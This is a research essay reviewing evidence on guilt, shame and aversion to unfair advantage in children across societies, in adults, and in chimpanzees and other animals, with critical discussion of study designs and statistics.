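Meriste finds it uncharitable to tell people that they are confused about their own feelings, and argues that survivor guilt is centrally about comparative injustice. On this view, survivors are troubled because they fared better than others who deserved no less. This seems right as a description. An advantage can be unfair even if nobody acted unfairly, and a person who benefits from it may reasonably be uneasy. Whether we call that unease guilt matters less than whether it gives them a reason to do something about the advantage.

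What people themselves conclude does matter, however, because someone who decides that their guilt is unfounded has a reason to get rid of it and keep the advantage. Friends and therapists often encourage this by pointing out that the person did nothing wrong. Such reassurance doesn't always work, at least when someone has come to harm. Meriste describes drivers who killed someone through no fault of their own and felt guilty even though they knew it was an accident. They lost patience with being reminded of this.

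Guilt is also easy to confuse with shame. Guilty people are troubled by what they did or by what happened to someone else, while ashamed people are troubled by the kind of person they think it makes them. Repairing the damage can relieve guilt, but someone who is ashamed may prefer to hide. A rich person ashamed of their wealth, for example, can conceal it without giving any of it up. In *Forgive Them for I Have Sinned*, people prone to guilt tended to forgive others and people prone to shame did not, so the two dispositions seem to have different effects.

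Fear of envy can also lead someone who has more than their neighbours to share some of it, to avoid being resented. The philosopher David Velleman analyses guilt itself as anxiety about resentment, including the resentment a survivor might face from those who were less lucky. People who fear that others will actually resent them can escape the fear by keeping their advantage secret or by becoming too strong for anyone's resentment to matter. Secrecy doesn't help people who are anxious about deserving resentment, so of the two, only this anxiety could restrain an agent that nobody observes.

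### Whether the feeling changes the choice

Guilt restrains people only if they act on it. Gerdemann, McAuliffe and colleagues (2022), in *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness*, measured both feelings and choices in 192 children aged four to ten in and around Leipzig. In each round, a child chose one closed box of stickers for themselves and one for another child. In the unequal rounds, an experimenter secretly flipped the other child's box so that it gave out one sticker, while the chooser got four, so the chooser had unintentionally brought about an unfair result.

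After each round the chooser walked towards a depth-sensing camera, which recorded how upright they were. People tend to stand taller when they feel better. Until about five and a half, children stood taller after getting four stickers to the other child's one than after getting one each. By about eight and a half, they stood taller after getting one each. The pattern did not appear among children who split the stickers between themselves and a container instead of another child, so the older ones were not just reacting to the number of stickers.

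The choosers then decided once whether to accept or refuse a four-to-one division, and said how they felt about unequal and equal results. Among the eight- to ten-year-olds paired with another child, 42 per cent refused. But across all the paired children, those who felt worse about the unequal result were not significantly more likely to refuse it (p = 0.415). Posture didn't predict refusal among the older children either. Among children who had divided stickers with the container, those who felt bad about the unequal result were more likely to refuse it (p = 0.002), although there was no other child to feel guilty about.

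This is a reason not to treat refusals as a measure of guilt, but it doesn't prove that guilt has no influence. Each child made only one choice, there were only about 95 pairs, and the estimate pointed towards more refusals among children who felt worse. The children also described their feelings after choosing, and the choice itself may have changed how they felt. Posture can't distinguish guilt from shame, or from sympathy for the child who got less. Gerdemann and colleagues suggest comparing children who caused the unequal result with children who only saw it happen, since only the first group should feel guilty.

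They also suggest that the gap between feeling and choice may arise because children can't foresee that they will feel bad once they are ahead. Guilt felt afterwards might lead someone to give something back, but it can't stop them from taking it. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* likewise stresses that anticipated guilt deters people from harming others. An agent that has never had great power may have little idea how it would feel about abusing that power.

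*Distinguishing neural correlates of context-dependent advantageous- and disadvantageous-inequity aversion* (Gao and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that guilt can alter choices. In each round of this brain-imaging experiment, a participant and an anonymous partner estimated numbers of dots, and if either was wrong, the partner might receive a painful stimulus. The participant then chose how to divide money between them. When participants' own mistakes had caused the pain, they were more averse to getting more money than their partner, and less averse to getting less, than in other rounds.

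The scans also suggested that the brain handles the two kinds of inequity differently. Changes in how much participants minded being ahead correlated with activity in the front of the insula, a region involved in emotion and bodily feeling, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about others. Changes in how much they minded being behind correlated with activity further back in the insula, in the amygdala and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the researchers link to emotion and conflict. This supports treating α and β separately, and makes it less likely that people who hate being behind will hate being ahead for the same reason.

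However, brain activity that accompanies a choice does not necessarily cause it. Participants in this experiment felt guilty about having just caused a stranger pain, and they were willing to give up some of their advantage over that stranger. People who are ahead through luck alone, and have hurt nobody, may feel much less pressure to do the same.

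## Children who refuse the larger share, and societies where they do not

Children who get the larger share in the Inequity Game do so by luck alone and have hurt nobody. Whether they refuse it depends largely on their age and where they are growing up.

### Boston, ages four to eight

Blake and McAuliffe tested 178 pairs of children in Boston parks. Each deciding child faced only one kind of unequal division, either four sweets to one in their own favour or the reverse. The table shows how many children refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

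| Age | When ahead (4–1) | When behind (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 21 | 12 of 22 |
| 5 | 4 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 6 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 15 |
| 7 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| 8 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 14 |

Children of every age refused splits that gave them less than the other child significantly more often than they refused equal splits. Only the eight-year-olds also refused splits that gave them more. Several of them turned down all six unequal splits, giving up 24 sweets, and about half gave up at least 16.

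Blake and McAuliffe describe a sudden change at age eight in how often children refuse the larger share. The counts look more gradual, rising from none of the four-year-olds to 40 per cent of the seven-year-olds and 77 per cent of the eight-year-olds. There were only 13 eight-year-olds. They refused significantly more often than the seven-year-olds, but not significantly more often than the six-year-olds.

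The practice rounds make it unlikely that younger children thought a four-to-one division unfair but could not resist four sweets. In one of these rounds, the deciding child could have one sweet while the other child got none, and children aged four to six accepted this as readily as one sweet each. Yet children of the same ages would often give up one sweet to stop another child from getting four. The seven-year-olds refused the one-sweet advantage more often than an equal split, though as a group they did not refuse the larger advantage. Perhaps they had begun to mind being ahead, but not enough to give up four sweets.

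Blake and McAuliffe also timed the choices. Eight-year-olds took longer over four-to-one divisions than over equal ones, even when they accepted. Younger children showed no such delay. The few younger children who refused took longer than those who accepted, so they may have felt some conflict, but most seem to have felt none.

### The adult and the other child

Children might refuse an unfair division to get the adult to hand out sweets differently. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues tested this in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013) with 124 pairs of children aged four to nine. The experimenter chose the division in half the rounds, and shuffled cards determined it in the other half. Most children understood that the experimenter couldn't know the next card, but they refused just as often in both cases, so they apparently weren't trying to influence the adult.

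In a second experiment, 201 children played alone, and the sweets on the far tray would go back in the bag. Eight- and nine-year-olds, who often refused four sweets when a partner would get one, rarely refused them when there was no partner. But many children still turned down one sweet when four lay on the other tray. The dislike of being behind is therefore partly disappointment at missing a bigger reward they can see, while the dislike of being ahead requires another person.

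This makes refusing an advantage better evidence of concern for fairness than refusing a disadvantage. It doesn't show whether the children cared about the partner or about the partner's opinion of them, because adding a partner also adds a witness.

### Throwing away the extra one

In the Inequity Game, a child can avoid being ahead only by taking a sweet from someone who already has less. *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity* (Shaw and Olson, 2012) used a task without this drawback. An adult with five erasers to give as prizes puts two in front of the child and two aside for an absent child, then asks whether to give the fifth to the child who is present or throw it away. Throwing it away leaves each child with two and takes nothing from the absent child. Six- to eight-year-olds preferred to throw it away.

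In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment in Finland with 120 children, 24 at each age from four to eight. Ninety-two of them threw the fifth eraser away. More than half of the four-year-olds kept it, but only one of the eight-year-olds did. The five-year-olds already tended to throw it away, which is earlier than most other studies have found. Nylund, one of the researchers, writes in a thesis on the same children that this tendency increased gradually with age.

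In the Fehr–Schmidt model, keeping the eraser is worth 3 − β and throwing it away is worth 2, so only someone with a β above 1 would throw it away. Most of these children did so, even though the model rules out values that high.

However, a spare eraser is worth little to a Finnish child whose school supplies them. Some of the children said afterwards that they hadn't realised they would get to keep the erasers, and one wanted to be told that the bin wasn't real. The task also took place at school or day care, where children may look for the answer adults want. And when the children first had four erasers to divide between two imaginary boys, 25 of the 120 threw the last two away, although sharing them would have been fair. So a few of the later refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

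### Relatives, friends and reputation

Biologists have two standard explanations for why animals give things up for others. One is kinship, since helping a relative helps to pass on shared genes. The other is reciprocity, in which a favour is returned later. If children dislike being ahead because of kinship, they should treat siblings better than friends or strangers. If the reason is reciprocity, they should favour both siblings and friends over strangers, whom they may never meet again.

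To test this, Antfolk and colleagues asked 106 of the Finnish children to divide five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger, with the bin again available. The children gave the other three almost the same number, about one eraser each on average. Among those aged six to eight, 52 of 63 gave everyone one eraser and threw the fifth away. About half the younger children did the same. Most of the children who threw none away kept the extra eraser for themselves.

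The result supports neither explanation, but the test was weak. A child who gave the fifth eraser to a sibling would have ended up behind that sibling, and children dislike being behind from an early age. This dislike could have hidden a preference for relatives or friends. Antfolk and colleagues suggest a better test, in which each child is offered the extra eraser when the only other recipient is a sibling, a friend or a stranger.

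Another experiment did find that children's choices depended on who the other child was. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) let children choose between one sweet each and two for themselves with none for the other. Blake and McAuliffe report that eight-year-olds chose the equal split about half the time when the other child was a classmate, but only 12 per cent of the time when the child was from another class. Researchers who later reanalysed the data found a miscoded variable and could not clearly reproduce an effect of group membership in this game. If the effect is real, it would limit how far the aversion could protect outsiders.

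Antfolk and colleagues suggest that children may refuse an advantage to show others that they would make good allies. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* tested whether this signal works. The researchers expected eight- and nine-year-olds to prefer partners who had refused an advantage, but the children avoided them. A partner who would destroy five sweets to prevent an unfair split is fair, but working with them can mean getting fewer sweets. Children may still refuse an advantage because they mistakenly believe it will impress their peers, or because they want to please the adults, but refusing doesn't seem to gain them partners.

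### Seven societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, extended the tray-and-handle experiment to six more places. They tested 866 pairs of children aged four to fifteen, and 437 of those pairs faced divisions that favoured the deciding child. The seven sites were Boston; Antigonish, a small university town in Canada; Dakar, Senegal; and villages in India, Mexico, Peru and Uganda.

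In all seven societies, children gave up a treat to stop another child from getting more. They did this by age four to six in the United States and Canada, and by about ten in Mexico, where it appeared latest. Children became more likely to refuse the larger share as they got older only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, where this behavior emerged several years after they began refusing the smaller share. In the other four societies, children accepted the larger share about as readily as an equal one.

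Blake and colleagues had expected to find the aversion in the two Western sites, where norms of equality are strong and adults often follow them even when they lose out by doing so, but they were surprised to find it in Uganda. They point out that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on Western ideas of fairness. They suggest testing this explanation in culturally similar Ugandan communities with different schools, where children should also refuse advantages if the explanation is wrong.

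They offer two further explanations for the Western results. Western parents encourage independence, which may lead children to worry earlier about their reputation among their peers. Alternatively, people who often trade with strangers may develop stronger norms of equal division, which their children then absorb. Earlier research had found that adults in societies with more market exchange make more equal offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. But the trade explanation doesn't fit the new sites very well. Dakar is a trading city of three million people, and its children did not refuse the larger share, while the Ugandan children, who did refuse it, came from farming villages of about 500.

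Children in the other four societies may also acquire the aversion later, and Blake and colleagues caution that its absence in childhood doesn't mean that adults lack it. They tested no communities of foragers or herders, and in most countries they tested only a single town or group of villages. The results for Peru, for example, come from at most a few hundred children near San Pedro de Saño.

Children in these places do object to unfairness in others. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, studied 535 children aged five to fifteen in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. According to *Children across societies punish unfairness*, a summary of the findings, children in all six countries would punish unfair sharing even at a cost to themselves. These countries include India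 and Peru, where children in the earlier study had not refused the larger share. A person can care enough about fairness to punish someone else's greed and still accept an unfair advantage. This is much better evidence that punishment by others restrains dominance than that a person's own discomfort at being ahead does.

### What response times add

A child may pull the green handle and accept four sweets out of habit. Older children might then refuse more often only because they take longer to decide, not because they dislike being ahead more than younger children do. Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, using videos of 807 children from the seven-society study.

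They fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a tug of war between two options. Evidence builds up unevenly towards accepting or refusing until it reaches a threshold, and the child pulls a handle. The model has four main quantities:

- the drift rate, which is how strongly the child's preferences pull towards one option;
- the threshold, which is how much evidence the child needs before acting;
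- the starting point, which captures any bias towards one handle before the child has considered the offer;
- the non-decision time, which covers looking at the trays and moving the hand.

Each quantity affects the pattern of choices and response times differently, so researchers can estimate each one separately. For example, slow hand movements delay every choice equally, whereas a weak preference makes response times more variable.

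The drift rate accounted for most of the differences between ages and countries in how children treated unequal offers. American children needed the least evidence before acting, and children in Canada and Senegal needed the most, but these differences did not explain who refused. Children also showed no general bias towards the green handle. Replacing the children's country with whether the two children knew each other made the model fit worse, so familiarity doesn't explain the differences either.

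Amir and colleagues measured aversion to the larger share by subtracting the drift rate for equal offers from the drift rate for four-to-one offers. A negative result means that a child feels less drawn to the larger share than to one sweet each, though the child may still accept the larger share most of the time. By this measure, the aversion appeared at ages seven to nine in Uganda and ten to twelve in the United States and Canada. It did not appear at any age in the other four countries.

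The evidence only partly supports dividing the societies into three with the aversion and four without it. At ages ten to twelve, children in the United States and Canada differed reliably from those in Peru and Senegal, but Amir and colleagues report no such difference from children in India, Mexico or Uganda. In a separate analysis comparing the youngest and oldest children, the aversion clearly increased with age only in the United States, and by ages ten to twelve the Ugandan children no longer showed it reliably.

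The groups were small, averaging fewer than twenty pairs each, because Canada's 96 pairs and Uganda's 114 were split across two kinds of division and at least three age bands. The results for Mexico also conflicted between the two studies. Blake and colleagues found that the dislike of being behind appeared latest there, while Amir and colleagues found it in the youngest Mexican group, using videos of only 49 children. The evidence that children mind being ahead less than North American children do is reasonably good for Peru and Senegal but weak for India and Mexico.

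When experimenters asked the children why they had refused, some said that both should have the same amount, and others said that they didn't want the other child to get more. The mix of reasons varied between societies. Two children who both refuse may therefore have different motives, and only the one who wants equal amounts would clearly hold back from taking more than a fair share.

### Thrift and favours in China

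In these experiments, children can refuse an advantage only by throwing something away. *Waste Aversion Reduces Inequity Aversion Among Chinese Children*, by Zhang and Benozio, reports four studies with seven-year-olds in China, where adults emphasise thrift. The children accepted inequity rather than waste anything, whether they were dividing things between other people (83 children) or were recipients themselves (116 children).

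This suggests that some children who accept the larger share do mind having it, but mind waste more. A dislike of waste can't fully explain the seven-society results, though. Refusing one sweet when the other child would get four destroys five sweets, and so does refusing four when the other child would get one. A dislike of waste should therefore discourage both refusals, yet children in all seven societies were willing to refuse the smaller share. If norms of thrift also influenced children in those villages, they outweighed the dislike of getting more than the other child but not the dislike of getting less.

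Other researchers gave the eraser task to children in the United States, Israel and China. Most children in each country threw the fifth eraser away, though fewer did in China (about 70 per cent). Children were less willing to discard more valuable things, although about half chose to throw away the extra smartphone or money. So Chinese children show the aversion too, and it seems to depend on how much the children value what they would be wasting.

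In *5~9岁儿童不公平厌恶的发展及其影响因素*, a study of inequity aversion in Chinese children aged five to nine, the children showed little aversion to having more than others, whether they or someone else had made the division. This aversion increased when they were given a reason to think about their reputation.

Adults in China do teach children to share equally with everyone. The anthropologist Jing Xu studied preschool children in Shanghai who had been taught this by their teachers and parents. When left to themselves, the children shared strategically, giving things to those who might help them later. Xu compares this to *guanxi*, the exchange of favours among Chinese adults, about which many of them have mixed feelings. The children seem to have learned more from adults' behaviour than from their instructions.

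Adults in different countries also disagree about which inequalities between children are unfair. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which Cappelen, Falch, Huang and Tungodden asked over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway to make decisions with real money about pairs of children who had completed the same task. The two groups differed starkly in which inequalities they accepted, depending on their beliefs about merit, luck and childhood. A child who accepts the larger share may have learned from such adults that it is not unfair.

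### Adults who turn down generous offers

When 104 pairs of adults played the Inequity Game, they refused unequal divisions of candy whether they stood to get the larger or the smaller share. With tokens they could exchange for money, they refused only the divisions that gave them the smaller share. Adults may care less about sweets than children do, and so give up less when they refuse extra candy.

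In some places, adults playing the ultimatum game turn down offers of more than half the money. The anthropologist David Tracer found this among the Au and the Gnau, two groups of villagers in Papua New Guinea. Proposers often made such offers, and responders often refused them. Henrich and colleagues discussed the finding in their comparison of fifteen small-scale societies.

Henrich and colleagues attribute these refusals to the region's gift-giving customs rather than to a strong aversion to being ahead. People there gain status by giving, and someone who accepts a large gift, even an unsolicited one, owes the giver a return at a time the giver may choose. Until they repay it, they rank below the giver. Responders may therefore see an offer of 70 per cent of the money as a debt with unknown terms.

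Fear of obligation explains more of the pattern than fairness does. It explains why people make such generous offers, since the giver gains status. It also fits with refusing gifts from people who might later want something back. Researchers could, in principle, test this explanation by using a lottery to set the divisions. People who dislike having more than others should still refuse the larger share, while those who fear obligation should accept it because they would not owe anyone.

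The two motives have opposite implications for power. A villager who refuses a large gift to avoid being in someone's debt is protecting their own position. This motive can stop people from accepting subordination, which may help keep would-be patrons in check. But it gives nobody a reason to refrain from dominating others, because someone who seizes a resource owes no one a favour.

The evidence from China suggests more varied motives. In *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*, Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang (2004) had groups of three play the ultimatum game against each other and filmed their discussions. Each responding group said in advance which offers it would accept. In the later published version, 53 per cent of responders planned to accept some offers but refuse higher ones.

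The recordings show what group members said to one another as they decided, which is better evidence of their motives than the choices alone. Only some of their reasons had to do with fairness. Some members expressed concern for the other side, or gave ethical or emotional reasons. Others gave high offers little thought because they did not expect them, followed rules their group had made up, or disliked particular numbers.

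A group that decides in advance to refuse 80 per cent of the money also loses nothing unless a proposer offers that much, which few would do. Its members may also want to look principled to each other. The 53 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would hand back a large sum once they had it.

### Learning the aversion from someone else

If children pick up the aversion from those around them, adults might too. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 200 American adults recruited online first responded to ultimatum offers of about 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then responded to 100 offers on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and after each choice saw what the Teacher would have preferred. For half the participants, the Teacher rejected only offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. For the other half, the Teacher also usually rejected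 offers that gave the Teacher more. Finally, all participants responded to offers for themselves again.

People whose Teacher disliked being ahead became more likely to reject offers that put them ahead. Their rejection rate rose 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of around 70 cents, and 15 points more for offers of around 90 cents. They also came to rate these offers as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

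Participants in the first experiment might have memorised a response to each offer, so in a second experiment with another 200 people, Zhang and colleagues withheld the Teacher's views on the most unequal offers. Participants who had seen the Teacher reject 70 cents still became more likely to reject 90 cents, and their rejection rate rose 12 percentage points more than the comparison group's. A model in which people estimate how much the Teacher minds being ahead and being behind (similar to β and α in the Fehr–Schmidt model) predicted participants' choices better than models in which people learn a separate response to each offer.

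However, the comparison group had a Teacher who accepted every generous offer, and may have learned to do the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without a neutral Teacher, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from one group learning to refuse and how much from the other learning to accept. The journal, eLife, called the finding important but the evidence incomplete. Participants also went straight from learning to choosing, with less than a dollar at stake each time, so the experiments don't show whether the change would last or would hold with more money at stake. Some participants may have done what they guessed the experimenters wanted.

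Still, even a small and temporary effect shows that adults can shift towards refusing an advantage after about a hundred examples. They can presumably shift the other way as easily. People who rise to power often spend years among others who take whatever they can get, which is far more exposure than this experiment provided.

### A learned norm or a late-maturing disposition

The aversion could instead be a disposition that matures late, as adult teeth do. Antfolk and colleagues note that it appears around the same time as adrenarche, a rise in adrenal hormones some years before puberty, and as children get better at understanding what others think. Late maturation would explain why children in Boston and Finland change at broadly similar ages without being deliberately taught to throw away sweets or erasers.

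But children in Peru and Senegal also go through adrenarche, and at twelve they still accepted the larger share. Maturation alone therefore can't explain why some children refuse it, though it could explain the dislike of getting less, which appeared in every society studied. Blake and McAuliffe suggest that natural selection has made it easier for children to learn to reject a disadvantage than an advantage, because a competitor's gain is often one's own loss.

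By the age of three, most children say that people should share equally, according to Amir and colleagues, but many American children go on taking the larger share for another five years. Learning the norm therefore cannot fully explain why children come to refuse the larger share. Amir and colleagues point to research suggesting that older children become more responsive to the norms of their own society.

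Both accounts are probably partly right. As children mature, they become willing to follow local norms at their own expense, and those norms determine whether this includes refusing an advantage. The species difference reported in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) fits this account, because people rely heavily on learning norms from each other, but it would also fit an inborn human disposition. A more direct test would be to expose children to different standards of fairness, as Blake and colleagues proposed in 2015.

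Once people internalise a learned aversion to unfair advantage, it can still restrain them. But it would restrain only those who grew up, or spent long enough, among others who refuse unfair advantages, and only from taking the advantages those others taught them to see as unfair. Someone who learned as a child to split sweets equally may also have learned that a chief, a boss or an eldest son is entitled to more.

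## Whether other primates refuse to be favoured

Nobody teaches chimpanzees to share equally, so if they also gave up food to avoid getting more than others, the human aversion to unfair advantage could not come entirely from learned norms. The main evidence that they do comes from one experiment in Texas. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, cite it as the exception to a general rule that non-human animals do not refuse an unfair advantage.

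### Trading tokens for food

In the token-exchange task, an experimenter gives an animal a token, such as a piece of plastic pipe, and then holds out a hand for it. An animal that returns the token gets some food. Two animals take turns in view of each other, and the experimenter can give both the same food or give one of them something better. An animal refuses if it won't take the token, won't return it or won't accept the food.

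The task became famous in 2003, when the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal used it with capuchin monkeys. A monkey that got cucumber while its neighbour got a grape often stopped trading, and some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Most later studies have also tested animals that get less than a partner.

A refusal in this task affects only the animal that refuses. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, compare the task to the impunity game, in which a person who rejects an offer gets nothing while the proposer keeps their share. A favoured animal that gives up its grape therefore ends up with less than its partner, which still gets some food.

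This makes such a refusal even harder to explain with the Fehr–Schmidt model than a child's refusal in the Inequity Game. Suppose a grape is worth 2 to a chimpanzee and its partner's carrot is worth 1. Trading for the grape is worth 2 − β and refusing is worth −α, so the chimpanzee should refuse only if β is above 2 + α, but Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1.

### Sixteen chimpanzees in Texas

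In *Mechanisms underlying responses to inequitable outcomes in chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes*, Brosnan, Talbot and colleagues (2010) tested ten male and six female chimpanzees at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas. They paired each animal with a same-sex member of its own group. All 16 preferred grapes to carrots but would eat carrots when there was nothing else. In each session the two animals took turns, with 25 chances each to trade, and containers of both foods were always in view.

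Male chimpanzees refused more often when they got carrots and their partner got grapes than when both got carrots, while females showed no such difference. Chimpanzees that got grapes also refused more often when their partner got a carrot than when both got grapes (T+ = 95, n = 14, p = 0.008), which the researchers had not expected.

The figure of 95 comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researchers took the difference in each chimpanzee's refusals between the two conditions, ranked these differences by size, and added up the ranks of those that went in one direction. Two animals showed no difference, and the ranks of the other 14 add up to 105. A total of 95 means that nearly all the larger differences went the same way, but it doesn't measure how often the chimpanzees refused.

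Scientific American's *The Gospel of Wealth Fails the Inequity Test in Primates* misreported this statistic as a count, saying the result came from "95 trials". Each chimpanzee had 50 turns in the favoured role, which makes about 800 turns across all the chimpanzees. The article also presented the refusals as a foundation for social solidarity and said the chimpanzees had refused to enjoy their own reward while another suffered.

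But the chimpanzees hardly ever turned down a grape. When favoured animals refused, they mostly refused to trade the token, and only two ever refused the grape itself. When the experimenter handed out unequal food without asking for a token, only one chimpanzee refused a grape, and it did so four times. Brosnan and colleagues suggest that food is hard to give up once an animal has it. A chimpanzee that keeps its token does forgo a grape, but it may do so because it has lost interest in trading or is watching its partner.

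The result could also be a coincidence. The researchers ran more than thirty statistical tests on these 16 animals. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.008 or less would still be at least one in five. The experiment is therefore worth repeating before relying on the result.

### Why a favoured chimpanzee might hold back

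The two chimpanzees shared a den with no barrier between them. Brosnan and colleagues say that the favoured animals may have been concerned for their partners or wary of accepting better food next to a chimpanzee that could retaliate. Their experiment can't distinguish these motives. If the favoured chimpanzees held back because they feared an attack, their partners were restraining them, and the result is no evidence of internal restraint.

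Some details are evidence against the idea that the chimpanzees refused out of concern for their partners. The researchers also counted it as a refusal when a chimpanzee let its partner take the token or the food, but this was the rarest kind. An animal that wanted its partner to do better would have had more reason to hand over a grape than to stop trading.

Fear doesn't fully explain the refusals either. It should affect the weaker member of a pair more, yet the higher-ranking animals refused more often. However, this comparison did not separate refusals by favoured animals from other refusals. Keepers at the centre also gave high-ranking chimpanzees extra treats for not stealing food from subordinates at mealtimes, so these chimpanzees may have learned that holding back near another animal's food is sometimes rewarded.

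The favoured chimpanzees may also have been copying their partners. *When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain* (Hopper, 2013) reports that chimpanzees at the same centre were more likely to trade in a particular way if their partner did, even when it brought them no better food. In the 2010 experiment, males that got the carrots often stopped trading, and the males with the grapes may have followed. Researchers could check whether the favoured animals tended to refuse just after their partners did.

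A better test would put the partner behind a barrier, where it could see the grapes but not reach the animal eating them. If fear explains the refusals, they should become less common.

### Refusing an advantage to keep a partner

Brosnan and de Waal have proposed why a favoured animal might hold back even if nobody is about to attack it. They call a dislike of getting less than a partner "first-order" inequity aversion, and a dislike of getting more "second-order". An animal that works with unrelated partners needs to notice when it is getting a poor deal, so that it can protest or find a better partner. The partner who is ahead then risks losing a useful ally, and may do better to give up some of its advantage before the other animal objects.

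To refuse an advantage, an animal must predict how its partner will react and have enough self-control to pass up food within reach. Brosnan and de Waal think this may be why only humans and chimpanzees have shown second-order inequity aversion, which is discomfort at getting more than a partner. In their view, fairness evolved to keep cooperation going rather than for the sake of equality.

Two other experiments show that chimpanzees will settle for less when they need a partner's help. Proctor and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between a token that split food equally and one that favoured the chooser. They chose the equal split more often when the partner had to agree than when it had no say. Partners never refused an offer, but some spat water or hit the mesh when the offer was selfish. In an experiment by Melis and colleagues, two chimpanzees had to work together for either five pieces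 of food each or ten for one and one for the other. The dominant animal preferred the ten, but the pair worked for the equal division on almost half the trials.

In both cases, the weaker animal could withhold something the stronger one needed. This is an external restraint, and Proctor and colleagues' chimpanzees became more selfish when their partners lost that power. A dominant animal that could get the food alone would have no such reason to share it.

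A dislike of being ahead that evolved because it helped animals keep partners might persist in an animal that no longer needs any, just as people enjoy sugar when they already have plenty to eat. But Brosnan and de Waal's account emphasises predicting how a partner will react. If an animal holds back only because it foresees a protest, it should stop holding back once protests can't hurt it.

Their account also suggests that animals should react less to inequity in long-standing relationships, because old partners are hard to replace. One group of chimpanzees that had lived together for 30 years reacted little to getting less than a partner. But the Texas groups had been together for at least as long, and their males reacted strongly.

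### Chimpanzees that took the larger share

Brosnan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier token-exchange studies had found no reluctance among chimpanzees and capuchins to be favoured. When other researchers tried versions of the ultimatum game, chimpanzees and bonobos accepted almost any division, however much it favoured the other animal.

Ulber and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo with a machine that two animals had to operate together. Both pulled a rope to bring cherry tomatoes down onto two plates, and one could then pull a strap to bring the plates within reach. Sometimes this animal's plate held five tomatoes and its partner's held one. In a comparison condition, the animal was alone and a solid panel blocked access to the other plate.

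The chimpanzees showed no more reluctance to take five tomatoes when the other plate held one than when both held five. Having a partner present made no difference. They objected mostly when they had one tomato and the other plate had five, usually by begging or trying to get at the other food. They did this whether or not another chimpanzee was there to eat the five.

This also casts some doubt on the idea that fear generally makes chimpanzees refuse an advantage. The partners were two high-ranking males, who could walk round and take food from the favoured animal. A partner who was getting less did this five times, mostly to the two youngest chimpanzees. The favoured animals had some reason to worry, but still took the larger share. However, each was offered it only four times with a partner present, compared with 50 times in Texas, so the experiment could easily have missed an occasional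 refusal.

Ulber and colleagues contrast the chimpanzees with 64 children aged three and four, who used a similar machine, some alongside a puppet and the others without a partner. The children rarely refused sweets either, doing so in about 4 per cent of the trials in which they got five. But those with a puppet often shared, most commonly giving it two of their five sweets, which left each with three. Because of this sharing, Ulber and colleagues find a dislike of being ahead at an age when the children in Boston still accepted the larger share.

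The comparison between children and chimpanzees is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted sharing as a sign of aversion only in the children. For the chimpanzees, they counted just refusals and attempts to get more food. Sharing may also come from kindness, so the experiment is better evidence of young children's willingness to help a worse-off partner than of their dislike of the gap.

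Hamann and colleagues found a stronger contrast in an earlier experiment. When three-year-olds had worked together to get rewards and one had received more, they evened out the rewards nearly 80 per cent of the time. Chimpanzees that had worked together competed for the food and tried to monopolise it.

Hopper let 16 chimpanzees get a grape instead of celery by returning a token through a small picture frame hung on the mesh. They used the frame whenever they had been getting celery, whether their partner had been getting celery or grapes, so they apparently wanted better food rather than equal food. But the partner had a frame too, so a chimpanzee that used its own would not necessarily get better food than the other.

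In a more direct comparison, Hopper and others found that female chimpanzees refused more often when they got less than their partner than when they got more, while males refused about equally often in both cases. This doesn't show whether either sex minded being ahead, which would require comparing an advantage with an equal division. The sex difference is also roughly the reverse of the one in the 2010 study, where only males reacted to getting less. Because both samples were small, the reversal suggests that at least one of the differences was due to chance.

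### Disappointment as a rival explanation

An animal that sees a grape and gets a carrot may be disappointed whether or not another animal gets the grape. To separate disappointment from a dislike of inequity, researchers can show both animals a grape and then give both carrots, or put the grape in an empty cage. If the animal refuses the carrot as often as it does when a partner gets the grape, the partner's advantage isn't causing the refusals.

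Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, examined this question by combining the original records from 23 studies, which covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They compared how likely an animal was to refuse under different conditions.

| Comparison | Change in the odds of refusing | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
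| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 29% higher | 3% lower to 72% higher | 0.09 |
| Better food on display, whoever gets it | 67% higher | 11% to 160% higher | 0.03 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on display | no change | 32% lower to 41% higher | 0.99 |

Animals were more likely to refuse poor food when the experimenter handled better food or a partner ate it. Once Ritov and colleagues allowed for this, a partner's better treatment made no detectable difference. They also found no effect of inequity when they looked separately at chimpanzees and capuchins, the two most-tested species. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect, and an aversion might still appear in some individuals or in other tasks. The analysis left out studies of dogs, which often report that dogs dislike getting less, because those studies measure the aversion differently.

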